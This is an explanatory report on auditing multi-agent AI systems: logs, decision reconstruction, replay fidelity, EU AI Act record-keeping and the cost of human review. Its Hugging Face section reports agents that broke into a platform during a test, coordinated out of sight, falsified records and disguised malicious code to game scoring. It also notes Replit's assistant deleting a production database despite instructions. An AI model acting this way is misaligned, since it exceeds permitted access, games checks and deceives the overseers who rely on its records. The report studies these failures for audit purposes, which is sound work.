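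The lender's agents could bypass such a channel without intending to hide anything. If the intake agent writes a note in the shared application files and the risk agent reads it, the intake agent has influenced the risk agent without sending a message. The lender would have to log changes to those files too. All of Audita's tests were simulations, so the 0.157 isn't an estimate of how much an auditor would miss in a real company.

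### Evidence from existing systems

No study has yet measured all five dimensions on one working system and then audited it. Nian and colleagues instead offer three separate pieces of evidence, each from a tool that members of their group built.

The first is a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the scan didn't examine any logs, and a project with insecure tools could still record every call in full.

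Some of the 617 findings may also be false positives. Only 134 of them, or 22%, were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of the dismissed findings reflected permissions that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose, so the share of false positives may be different for the six projects. The 617 findings are at best indirect evidence that agent systems are hard to audit.

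Good records needn't slow agents down much. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These times cover the entire check, so signing alone takes less. Aegis would add about 42 milliseconds to the loan run described earlier, which made five tool calls.

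False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for the lender than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the lender's calls were similar, and each application needed five, Aegis would wrongly flag at least one call in about 6% of applications ($1 - 0.988^5$). Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of agents behind it, so its records only partly show who was responsible.

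Logs may be missing altogether, for example because someone copied an agent's report into an email. Implicit execution tracing hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right keys can use to identify which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

The method did much worse in a test that removed all agent identifiers. It named the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, while other methods reached at most 4%. A random choice among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a simple choice of agent, but the result is weak evidence either way. The lender would also have to build the signal into its agents beforehand. Because the signal is only in the agents' text, it could help show which agent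 wrote a risk report, but not who ordered a payment or whether the payment followed policy.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after it is on the market, and allow the organization using it to monitor its operation.

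Du and Chen write that this obligation is already in force, but it isn't. The original date was 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act then postponed it, and took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
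|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses, according to the National Law Review, so a lender in the EU would have until December 2027.

The Act is much vaguer about what to log. The appliedAI Institute points out that it gives no specific guidance on which data a system should record. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows their official standards can presume it complies. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the European Parliament's timeline lists the rest as still in development.

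It's therefore unclear whether system A's log would be good enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the Act when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs don't show. On this reading, the approvers missing from A's log would be a legal problem as well as a practical one. But this is an interpretation of the Act, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

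Current international guidance on agents is more specific about who should do what. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their settings, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also let users inspect what an agent did for them. The organization that deploys the agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestrator is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

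The same guidance recommends that every agent have a unique identity and a time-limited credential that it can't pass on, with proof of who authorized it. That would prevent system A's problem, because the approval agent couldn't approve a loan under a loan officer's name. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and practices for systems with several agents are less mature than those for single agents.

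### Privacy, storage and box-ticking

A log complete enough for an audit can contain a lot of private information. The lender's log would include payslips, debts and credit reports. European privacy law requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to reconcile that requirement with detailed logs.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and short summaries, and keeping the full documents in a separate store with stricter access. If someone later produces a payslip, the hash shows whether it is the one the agent read. The lender can also delete a payslip it no longer needs without breaking the hash chain. Hashing protects short values less well, because anyone can hash every plausible monthly income and see which one matches, unless the lender adds a secret value before hashing.

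Removing data can also make a policy undecidable. If the lender has a rule about debt-to-income ratio, and the log has only a hash of the income, an auditor can't check the rule once the payslip is deleted. The lender should therefore list the rules it wants to be able to check, keep the fields those rules need for as long as an audit is possible, and delete the rest.

Logs can affect the privacy of loan officers as well as applicants. A log that names the approver of each loan also shows how many loans each officer handles and how quickly. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to surveil workers, and recommend also recording who looks at the logs.

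Text logs are easier to store than to search. The loan trace shown earlier has 5,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes, so the traces of a million applications would fit in about 20 gigabytes, though scanned documents would take up far more. A busy system can produce millions of entries, and Ojewale and colleagues expect that auditors will need software to summarize them and find likely violations.

The measures are also easy to inflate. Suppose the lender has ten policies and can check eight of them from system A's log, a decidability rate of 80%. The other two concern who approved a loan. If the lender adds 90 trivial policies that it can also check from the log, such as "every entry has a time", the rate rises to 98%, but the two important policies remain undecidable. The action coverage rate has the same weakness because it counts opening a payslip and approving a loan equally.

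The lender could guard against this by reporting results for its most important policies separately instead of averaging them. Someone other than the system's developers should choose those policies before seeing the logs. That person could also pick a few past loans and try to reconstruct each decision from the records alone. If the records didn't identify the approver, this would show up on the first loan.

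## Reconstructing and replaying a run

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant, who complains six months later, and an outside auditor has only the records. The auditor may want to establish what happened, such as which files the agents opened and what they decided. They may also want to know what evidence, rule and authority the decision was based on. Or they may want to reproduce the run to see whether the system would refuse the applicant again.

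Reaching one of these goals doesn't guarantee the others. A list of tool calls can show that the risk agent queried the credit bureau without showing which rule led to the refusal. If a rerun ends in another refusal, the auditor still doesn't know why the system refused the first time. An auditor can sometimes explain a decision that nobody can reproduce, for example because the vendor has withdrawn the model.

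### Which parts of a decision an outsider can recover

Log completeness metrics measure how much of a run a log covers. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, instead takes a single decision and grades how well an outsider could recover each of seven properties. The grades are:

- **F, fully fillable:** the evidence is present and complete.
- **P, partially fillable:** the evidence is split up or incomplete.
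- **S, structurally unfillable:** the records contain nothing of the required kind.
- **O, opaque:** the evidence exists in principle, but an outsider can't inspect it.

Solozobov used a program to grade one example trace for each of six toolkits and standards for building or monitoring agents.

| Property | Loan example | AWS Bedrock | LangSmith | Claude tool use | OpenAI Agents | OpenTelemetry (Google Vertex) | MCP |
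|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application and payslips | F | F | F | F | F | P |
| Policy basis | The lending rule | F | F | S | F | S | S |
| Operator identity | The person or account behind the run | F | F | F | F | F | S |
| Authorization envelope | What the agent had permission to do | F | F | F | F | S | F |
| Reasoning trace | The model's deliberation | O | O | O | O | O | O |
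| Output action | The refusal | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Post-condition state | The database afterward | F | S | F | F | S | P |
| Score | | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The score is out of seven, with one point for each F and half a point for each P. In every example, an outsider could recover the action but not the model's reasoning.

These grades aren't a good basis for choosing a toolkit, because each column comes from one handwritten example and only Solozobov checked the classifications. Bedrock gets an F for policy basis because its example includes a step that names a refund policy. Without that step, it would have got an S. The seven properties are more useful as a checklist for the lender's own logs.

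Solozobov also graded the public record of a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to make changes. The action got an F, but the policy basis and the authorization got an S. The public could learn what the agent did but not what it had permission to do. Replit's internal records may have contained more.

### Correct answers without a supporting record

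An auditor can also give the right answer when the records don't support it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using logs from a simulated bank. Before each action, the bank's agents listed the inputs they were relying on, using labels such as "in-3". In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited in-3. The log showed that the bill contained the account number, but only a separate table showed that in-3 was the bill.

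Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to identify the record that the agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on the table, and the correct response without it was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Reader | Table provided | Supported answers | Justified abstentions | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26, of which 22 matched the full record |
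| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21, of which 12 matched the full record |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 |

A test that compared answers only with the full record would have given Sonnet credit for 22 correct guesses. The guesses were reasonable because the bill was a plausible source for the account number. But Sonnet's other four answers were wrong, and a reader of its findings couldn't have told them apart from the 22. Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem, because both models made the same correct but unsupported guess in 11 cases.

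A short program that matched values and looked up labels responded correctly in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 wrong, so the lender should use a program for this kind of check. Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so their study doesn't show how often real logs lack such links. The lender could easily lose them, though. System A's handoffs list the documents behind each claim, but a reference to "document 3" is of little use without a record of which document that was.

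### Why the same settings can produce different output

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks which piece to add. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable piece. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, and a fixed seed makes the random choices repeat. In theory, either a temperature of zero or a fixed seed should make the output repeatable.

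Rounding can slightly change the probabilities a model computes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A service that processes many customers' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. If two pieces of text are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterward may differ.

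The model can also change. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that vendors update the models they host, so a firm may not be running the version it tested.

### What different kinds of replay can show

A replay can use recorded or fresh responses from the model, and recorded or fresh results from the tools.

| Model responses | Tool results | What the replay tests |
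|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Whether the surrounding software still takes the same steps when it gets the same responses |
| Recorded | Fresh | Whether the same actions have the same effects in a restored environment |
| Fresh | Recorded | Whether the model repeats its decision on the same evidence |
| Fresh | Fresh | What the system would do today |

Replaying a run from recorded outputs avoids the model's randomness, so developers use it to test repairs. The replay stops if a response is missing, so it can also reveal gaps in the log. But it can't show whether the model would give the same response again, or why it gave that response originally. It also can't show that the record is accurate, since a wrong income in the log doesn't interrupt the replay.

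*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that when a replay combines a fresh model with recorded tool results, the agent may make a tool call that it didn't make in the original run, and the log will have no result to return. The tester has to decide in advance how the replay will handle such a call.

### What has to match

Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the tester compares. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replays 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Each replay runs the recorded code in fresh copies of the apps, without calling a model. One set-up used the declared settings, including the seed, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every step.

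| What had to match the original run | Declared settings | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and final verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Final verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The remaining run in the last row exceeded its resource limits in both set-ups, so its result is unknown.

The strictest comparison makes the declared settings look much worse than they were. In 25 of the 29 rejected runs, the first difference was only in the text about when a login would expire. When Liu and Lu let these runs continue, 24 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the originals. But comparing only the verdicts is too lenient, because in the other four rejected runs the text and verdict matched while the database contained different data, including different password-reset codes.

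Two replays can match on all three counts and still behave differently if they continue. In one case where both set-ups passed every check, the agent had logged in 20 times. Each login produced a new access token with the declared settings, but the same token every time with the resets. Liu and Lu then added a step that logged out with the latest token. With the resets, this also disabled the first token, and a later attempt to change a playlist failed. With the declared settings, the change succeeded. The set-up that matched more of the original runs could therefore still be misleading about what would have happened next.

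The comparison also matters when the model generates new responses. In a follow-up study, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran two models three times each on 100 invented financial cases, such as transaction alerts. The table shows the average share of runs that agreed with the most common version for each case. With three runs, the lowest possible share is 33%.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
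|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Decision aside, the tools used and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| The tools, their order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of the differences are trivial, such as a reworded reason for passing a case to a person, but others change the evidence. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in one run it searched for earlier cases with a slightly different phrase and found none, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50.

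### Logging choices that prevented later checks

*Replayable Financial Agents* analyzed 2,957 older runs of the same kind, and the logs turned out to be too poor for some of the planned comparisons. Khatchadourian describes three faults:

- When an agent's decision varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool outputs empty. These were the cases in which an investigator would most want to see the outputs.
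- When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it recorded a default one without marking it as a default.
- The logs for Anthropic's models listed a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting. Anyone repeating the runs from the logs would have used the wrong configuration.

Claude Sonnet 4 examined the same record with a negative trade price in three runs, and the log shows the decision "quarantine" each time. The model called a tool to alert a person only in the first run. Because "quarantine" was the default for this task, the log doesn't establish that the model made the same decision three times, or that it made any valid decision at all.

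Records can also agree with each other and still be incomplete. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each. The records still agreed perfectly, and deleting every call didn't change that. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 runs, because the other 24 tasks didn't require any tools. An empty list of tool calls, like a log with no retries, can mean either that none happened or that none were recorded. Comparing the records with a second log, written by the software that carried out the calls, caught the deletions in all 48 runs.

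### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside reconstruction of the incident. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their private reasoning.

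The first set contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, which would have made it hard to tell how typical the attackers were. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the board by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

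These records showed which agent started the board, how the work was divided and how quickly the attack spread. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack.

The agents' motive is less certain. OpenAI first reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about scoring and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

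Other questions stayed open:

- **Falsified records.** At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the transcript didn't show what really ran. All the examples that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skillful falsification might have left no sign.
- **Deleted messages.** OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages but can't rule it out.
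- **The sudden stop.** Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time on July 12, and the investigators don't know why.

The investigators also couldn't reproduce the agents' behavior. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved with different instructions.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. One instance of the model missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading account of them.

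OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, these removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions. An outsider who has only the published report still can't check most of its findings against the records.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons count as evidence

Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence. They call it "management representation", an auditing term for what a company's managers say about their own accounts. Logs of orders and tool calls rank higher, followed by reruns, inspection of the model and outside confirmation. In their invented example, an agent reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

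Stated reasons can still explain behavior that would otherwise make little sense. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had found a way to generate answers that would have passed the test, but they kept looking for other ways to cheat. Their reasoning shows they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They were wrong, and nobody could have learned of the mistake from their actions alone.

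How far an auditor should trust an agent's explanation probably depends on whom the agent wrote it for. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless. In their private reasoning, though, agents were often open about cheating. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scoring system to see it. Agents that expect people to read their reasoning may be less candid. Many auditors won't see private reasoning, as the opaque grades in Solozobov's pilot suggest.

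The lender should therefore treat a stated reason as a claim to test. If the approval agent writes that it refused an applicant because of an unsteady income, an auditor can check whether the income in the payslips really varies and whether the agent had received that information before it decided. The lender can then rerun the decision many times each with the real income and with a steady one. If the agent refuses equally often in both cases, income probably wasn't the reason. These reruns test how the model behaves now, so they are only indirect evidence about the original decision.

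### A test that gives auditors only the records

The lender could measure reconstructability by testing how well auditors answer questions from the logs. It would run 20 applications through systems A and B in a test environment that keeps its own complete record. Someone outside the development team would then write five questions about each application, such as "Which income figure did the risk agent use?" and "Who approved the loan?" The correct answers would come from the complete record. An expert would also mark which questions can be answered from each system's own log.

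The auditors would see only the system's log. For each question, they would either give an answer and cite the entries that support it, or say that the question can't be answered from the log. The results for 100 questions might look like this.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, supported by the cited entries | 70 | 55 |
| Correct answer without adequate support | 5 | 20 |
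| Correct reply that the log doesn't settle the question | 15 | 10 |
| Any other response | 10 | 15 |

If the auditors were scored only on their answers, they would get 75 right for each system, but 20 of the 75 for system B would be guesses or answers they couldn't back up. The lender should report the rows separately, because an auditor could score well on the third row without learning anything about any loan, by always replying that the log was insufficient.

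The same auditors should examine both systems, in random order, so that differences in skill don't bias the comparison. Some logs should have a deleted or altered entry, and the auditors should get an outside record, such as the credit bureau's list of queries, that would let them detect it. A program can check that each cited entry exists and contains the value in the answer, but a person has to judge whether an entry supports a more complex claim, such as that the refusal followed the lender's policy.

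## Measuring how much human review a system needs

Review burden is the share of a system's output that people must check, or the time they must spend checking it, to keep escaped errors (those still present after review) within a stated limit. For example, a loan officer can check a loan decision before the lender pays out any money, while an auditor may examine it months later. The loan officer's checks take staff time every day, so the lender needs to know how many each system requires.

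$$\text{burden}(\varepsilon) = \text{smallest } \frac{n}{N} \text{ for which } \frac{\text{escaped errors}}{N} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $n$ is the number that people check and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. If each check takes $t$ minutes, the burden is $n \times t$ minutes. A burden means little without a limit, because the lender could cut its review time to zero by checking nothing.

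Suppose system A decides 700 of the 1,000 test applications alone and sends the other 300 to a loan officer, for example because a document is missing or compliance has objected. System B doesn't indicate which decisions are doubtful, so loan officers check all 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 100 | 100 |
| Applications sent to review | 300 | 1,000 |
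| Review time at six minutes each | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Escaped errors | 15 (1.5%) | 10 (1.0%) |

If the lender accepts errors in 2% of final decisions, A meets the limit with 30 hours of review. B could meet it with slightly less than 100 hours. Its reviewers found 90 of the 100 errors, so checking 889 randomly chosen applications would find about 80 and leave 20. If the limit is 1%, B barely meets it and A has to send more cases to review. At 0.5%, neither system can meet it with these reviewers, because they miss ten errors even when they check every application.

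The lender can count escaped errors here because its experts have already determined the correct decisions. For new applications, it would have to audit a random sample of final decisions, including some that no loan officer checked. If A's reviewers also find 90% of the errors in the cases they review, the 300 reviewed cases contained about 94 errors, of which the reviewers corrected 85 and missed about nine. The other six escaped errors were among the 700 cases that nobody checked.

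### The cost of review and rework

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, a model for estimating the cost of software projects in which agents do much of the work, converts human oversight into money. The formula adds the cost of reviewing outputs to the cost of correcting rejected ones:

$$C_{\text{human}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} K_i D_i W + \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, RW_i\, W$$

The terms for one of system B's loan applications might be as follows.

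| Term | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| $K_i$ | Number of points at which a person reviews task $i$ | 1 |
| $D_i$ | Average hours per review | 0.1 |
| $r_i$ | Share of such outputs that are rejected | 9% |
| $RW_i$ | Average hours a person spends on a rejected output | 0.5 |
| $W$ | Full hourly cost of the reviewer | $40 |

Review then costs 1 × 0.1 × $40 = $4.00 per application, and rework costs 0.09 × 0.5 × $40 = $1.80. The tokens that agents use on retries are a separate part of the model.

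ACEM has four levels of oversight, which determine the number of review points. At the lowest level, people review the agents' work only at milestones. At the next two, they review each piece of functionality or each task. At the highest, they approve every agent action, and El-Ramly recommends this level wherever regulation requires specific oversight. For the loan trace shown earlier, the highest level would have an officer approve up to ten actions instead of one decision, though each approval would probably be quicker.

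Nobody has yet tested ACEM on real projects, and El-Ramly leaves its constants for each organization to measure. There is some evidence that the costs it covers are important. El-Ramly cites a study of 22 developers and 110 tasks in which checking and correcting the AI model's work accounted for more of the effort than task size did.

But the formula has no term for errors that reviewers miss. A loan officer who approves every application after ten seconds brings $D_i$ close to zero and $r_i$ to exactly zero, so careless review appears to cost the least. The lender can therefore use ACEM to work out what a given amount of review costs, but not to decide how much review to do.

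### When a check pays

The lender can decide whether to check an output by comparing the expected minutes of work with and without the check. Let $q$ be the probability that the output is wrong and $c$ the loss from an undetected error, expressed in minutes of work. A check takes $v$ minutes and, if the output is wrong, finds the error with probability $s$. Repairing a found error takes $R$ minutes.

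$$\text{cost without a check} = qc$$

$$\text{cost with a check} = v + q s R + q(1-s)c$$

The check pays when the second cost is lower than the first, which simplifies to

$$q > \frac{v}{s(c - R)}$$

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses the example of a 27-minute check and an error that wastes 600 minutes. If the check finds every error and repairs take no time, checking saves time when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of outputs are wrong. If the check misses a quarter of the errors, the threshold rises to 27/(0.75 × 600) = 6%.

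The lender's check takes six minutes per application and finds 90% of errors. If each wrong decision loses the lender 600 minutes, checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 6/(0.9 × 600) = 1.1%. System A's 700 unchecked applications contain about six errors, or 0.8%, so under that assumption the lender is right not to check them.

The price matters a lot, though. Checking those 700 applications would take 70 hours and find about five errors, or one for every 14 hours of work. If a wrong decision costs the lender more than 14 hours of staff time, which seems likely for a $20,000 loan that the applicant can't repay, it should check them too. Lijo calls this price the break-even defect cost:

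$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{extra escaped errors per task}}$$

The difference of five errors between A and B could easily be due to chance, so the 14 hours is only a rough estimate.

Lijo applies the same measure to an experiment with business consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who worked alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, so they would break even if each extra error lost them about 47 minutes. Judged by time alone, this would look like a 30% improvement.

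Review time also limits how much a tool can speed up work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would be at most 404/(109 + 4.5) ≈ 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI announced that frontier models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but that figure excludes review time.

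### How long to check, and when to stop

Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to look. Lijo models a check as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within $V$ minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find it. A reviewer who minimizes the total cost stops when another minute of searching would save less than a minute of later work. At that point the share of outputs with an escaped error is

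$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

This doesn't depend on $q$, the system's own error rate. The following results use $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$.

| Outputs with an error | Best checking time | Outputs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better system saves review time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until it is good enough to need no review. Lijo found that this exact result fails for plausible search curves other than the one assumed. A more general result is that reviewers who trust a system too much check less and let more errors through. With the numbers above, a reviewer who believes a 20% error rate is 2% spends about 12 fewer minutes reviewing each output but adds 33.5 minutes to its total cost.

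The lender therefore needs evidence before it stops checking. If a share $q$ of outputs is wrong, the chance that $k$ checked outputs are all correct is $(1-q)^k$. For this to fall below 5%, $k$ has to be about $3/q$. Skipping review requires about 67 checked outputs without an error at Lijo's threshold of 4.5%, and about 270 at the lender's 1.1%. The checked outputs have to be the same kind of work as those that will go unchecked, because a clean record on small loans is weak evidence about large ones.

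### AI reviewers with a stated error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' filings, and Lijo put one wrong figure into some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the briefs with a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time. Its prompt set the time for each lookup at three minutes and the loss from each missed error at 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

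When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer mostly checked either every figure or none. At a 2% error rate, about three quarters of the reviews included no lookups. The share of reviews that covered every figure was 54% at a 5% error rate and 100% at rates of 10% or more.

A partial check would sometimes have been better. When Lijo allowed only one lookup, the reviewer still caught 32% of the errors because it often chose the suspicious line. At an error rate of 5%, the expected time is 27 minutes for checking everything, 30 minutes for checking nothing, and about 3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 ≈ 23 minutes for a single lookup.

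In another test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. The table compares reviewers given the true error rate with reviewers given a false rate of 3%.

| | Told 30% | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews without any lookup | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Briefs with an escaped error | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The false 3% rate reduced checking by about 21 minutes per brief but led the reviewer to miss errors equivalent to 135 minutes. The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become worse at recognizing errors. Telling it to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

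The experiment tested one model with the costs written into its prompt, so it isn't evidence of how loan officers would behave. It is more relevant to teams in which one agent reviews another's work. The reviewing agent may stop checking if its prompt describes the other agent as reliable, and the lender would see only that the system had become faster.

Review can also be unnecessary. Haiku's 140 briefs contained no errors before Lijo added some. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the final briefs had no errors either way.

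### Using stated confidence to choose what to check

Most systems fall between these extremes, with too many errors to skip review and too few to justify checking everything. People then need a way to choose which outputs to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much it helps if a tool states its confidence. The study used six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and checking whether an account balance matches its transactions. Four models did each kind of work in three set-ups, which makes 72 configurations:

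- **Plain:** the model does the task.
- **Cited:** it also quotes its source and states its confidence for each element of the answer, and declines to answer if the document doesn't support one.
- **Self-checked:** it then rereads its answer against the source and corrects it.

Ahuja judged each configuration by two standards. The demonstration standard required it to get everything right in one run on one case. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, identical answers to identical inputs, quotations that occur in the source, and confidence levels that help separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard.

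Accuracy was a problem in 22 of the 25 configurations that passed only the demonstration, but it was the only problem in two of them. The other three configurations failed only because their answers varied between runs. When asked whether an account balance matched its transactions, one open-weight model was right about half the time, no better than guessing, so one lucky run could have made it look capable in a demonstration. It gave the correct size of the discrepancy far less often.

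Ahuja then calculated how much review is needed to leave at most 1% of elements wrong. Reviewers check the elements in order of confidence, starting with the lowest and stopping at a threshold. Ahuja chose this threshold either in advance, by setting it on half of the cases and applying it to the other half, or with hindsight, by setting it on the same cases it was applied to.

| Set-up | Burden with hindsight | Burden with a threshold set in advance | Limit held on new cases | Time per task |
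|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cited | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checked | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Stating sources and confidence roughly halved the review burden, although the confidence levels weren't very informative. In the cited set-up, a correct element had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

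Self-checking lowered the burden slightly more, but part of this apparent saving may come from missing too many errors. It exceeded the limit in four of 20 configurations, compared with three for the cited set-up. It also took almost twice as long and didn't raise accuracy. Ahuja describes self-checking as the only set-up that failed to hold the limit, but the cited set-up also failed, and a difference of one configuration could easily be luck.

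The 100% figure for the plain set-up assumes that people can choose what to check only by stated confidence. All four models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error. After about 300 clean checks, the lender could reasonably stop reviewing such work under a 1% limit, whether or not the tool stated its confidence. It could also choose cases by other criteria, such as loan size or disagreement between agents.

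### Why hindsight makes review look cheaper

Thresholds chosen with hindsight usually understate the review burden because they fit the errors that happened to occur. Suppose the lender looks back at 500 decisions and finds that checking the 150 with the lowest confidence would have left five errors, its 1% limit. It reports a burden of 30%. On the next 500 applications, the same threshold leaves nine errors. To stay within the limit on new applications, the lender has to choose a stricter threshold and check more decisions.

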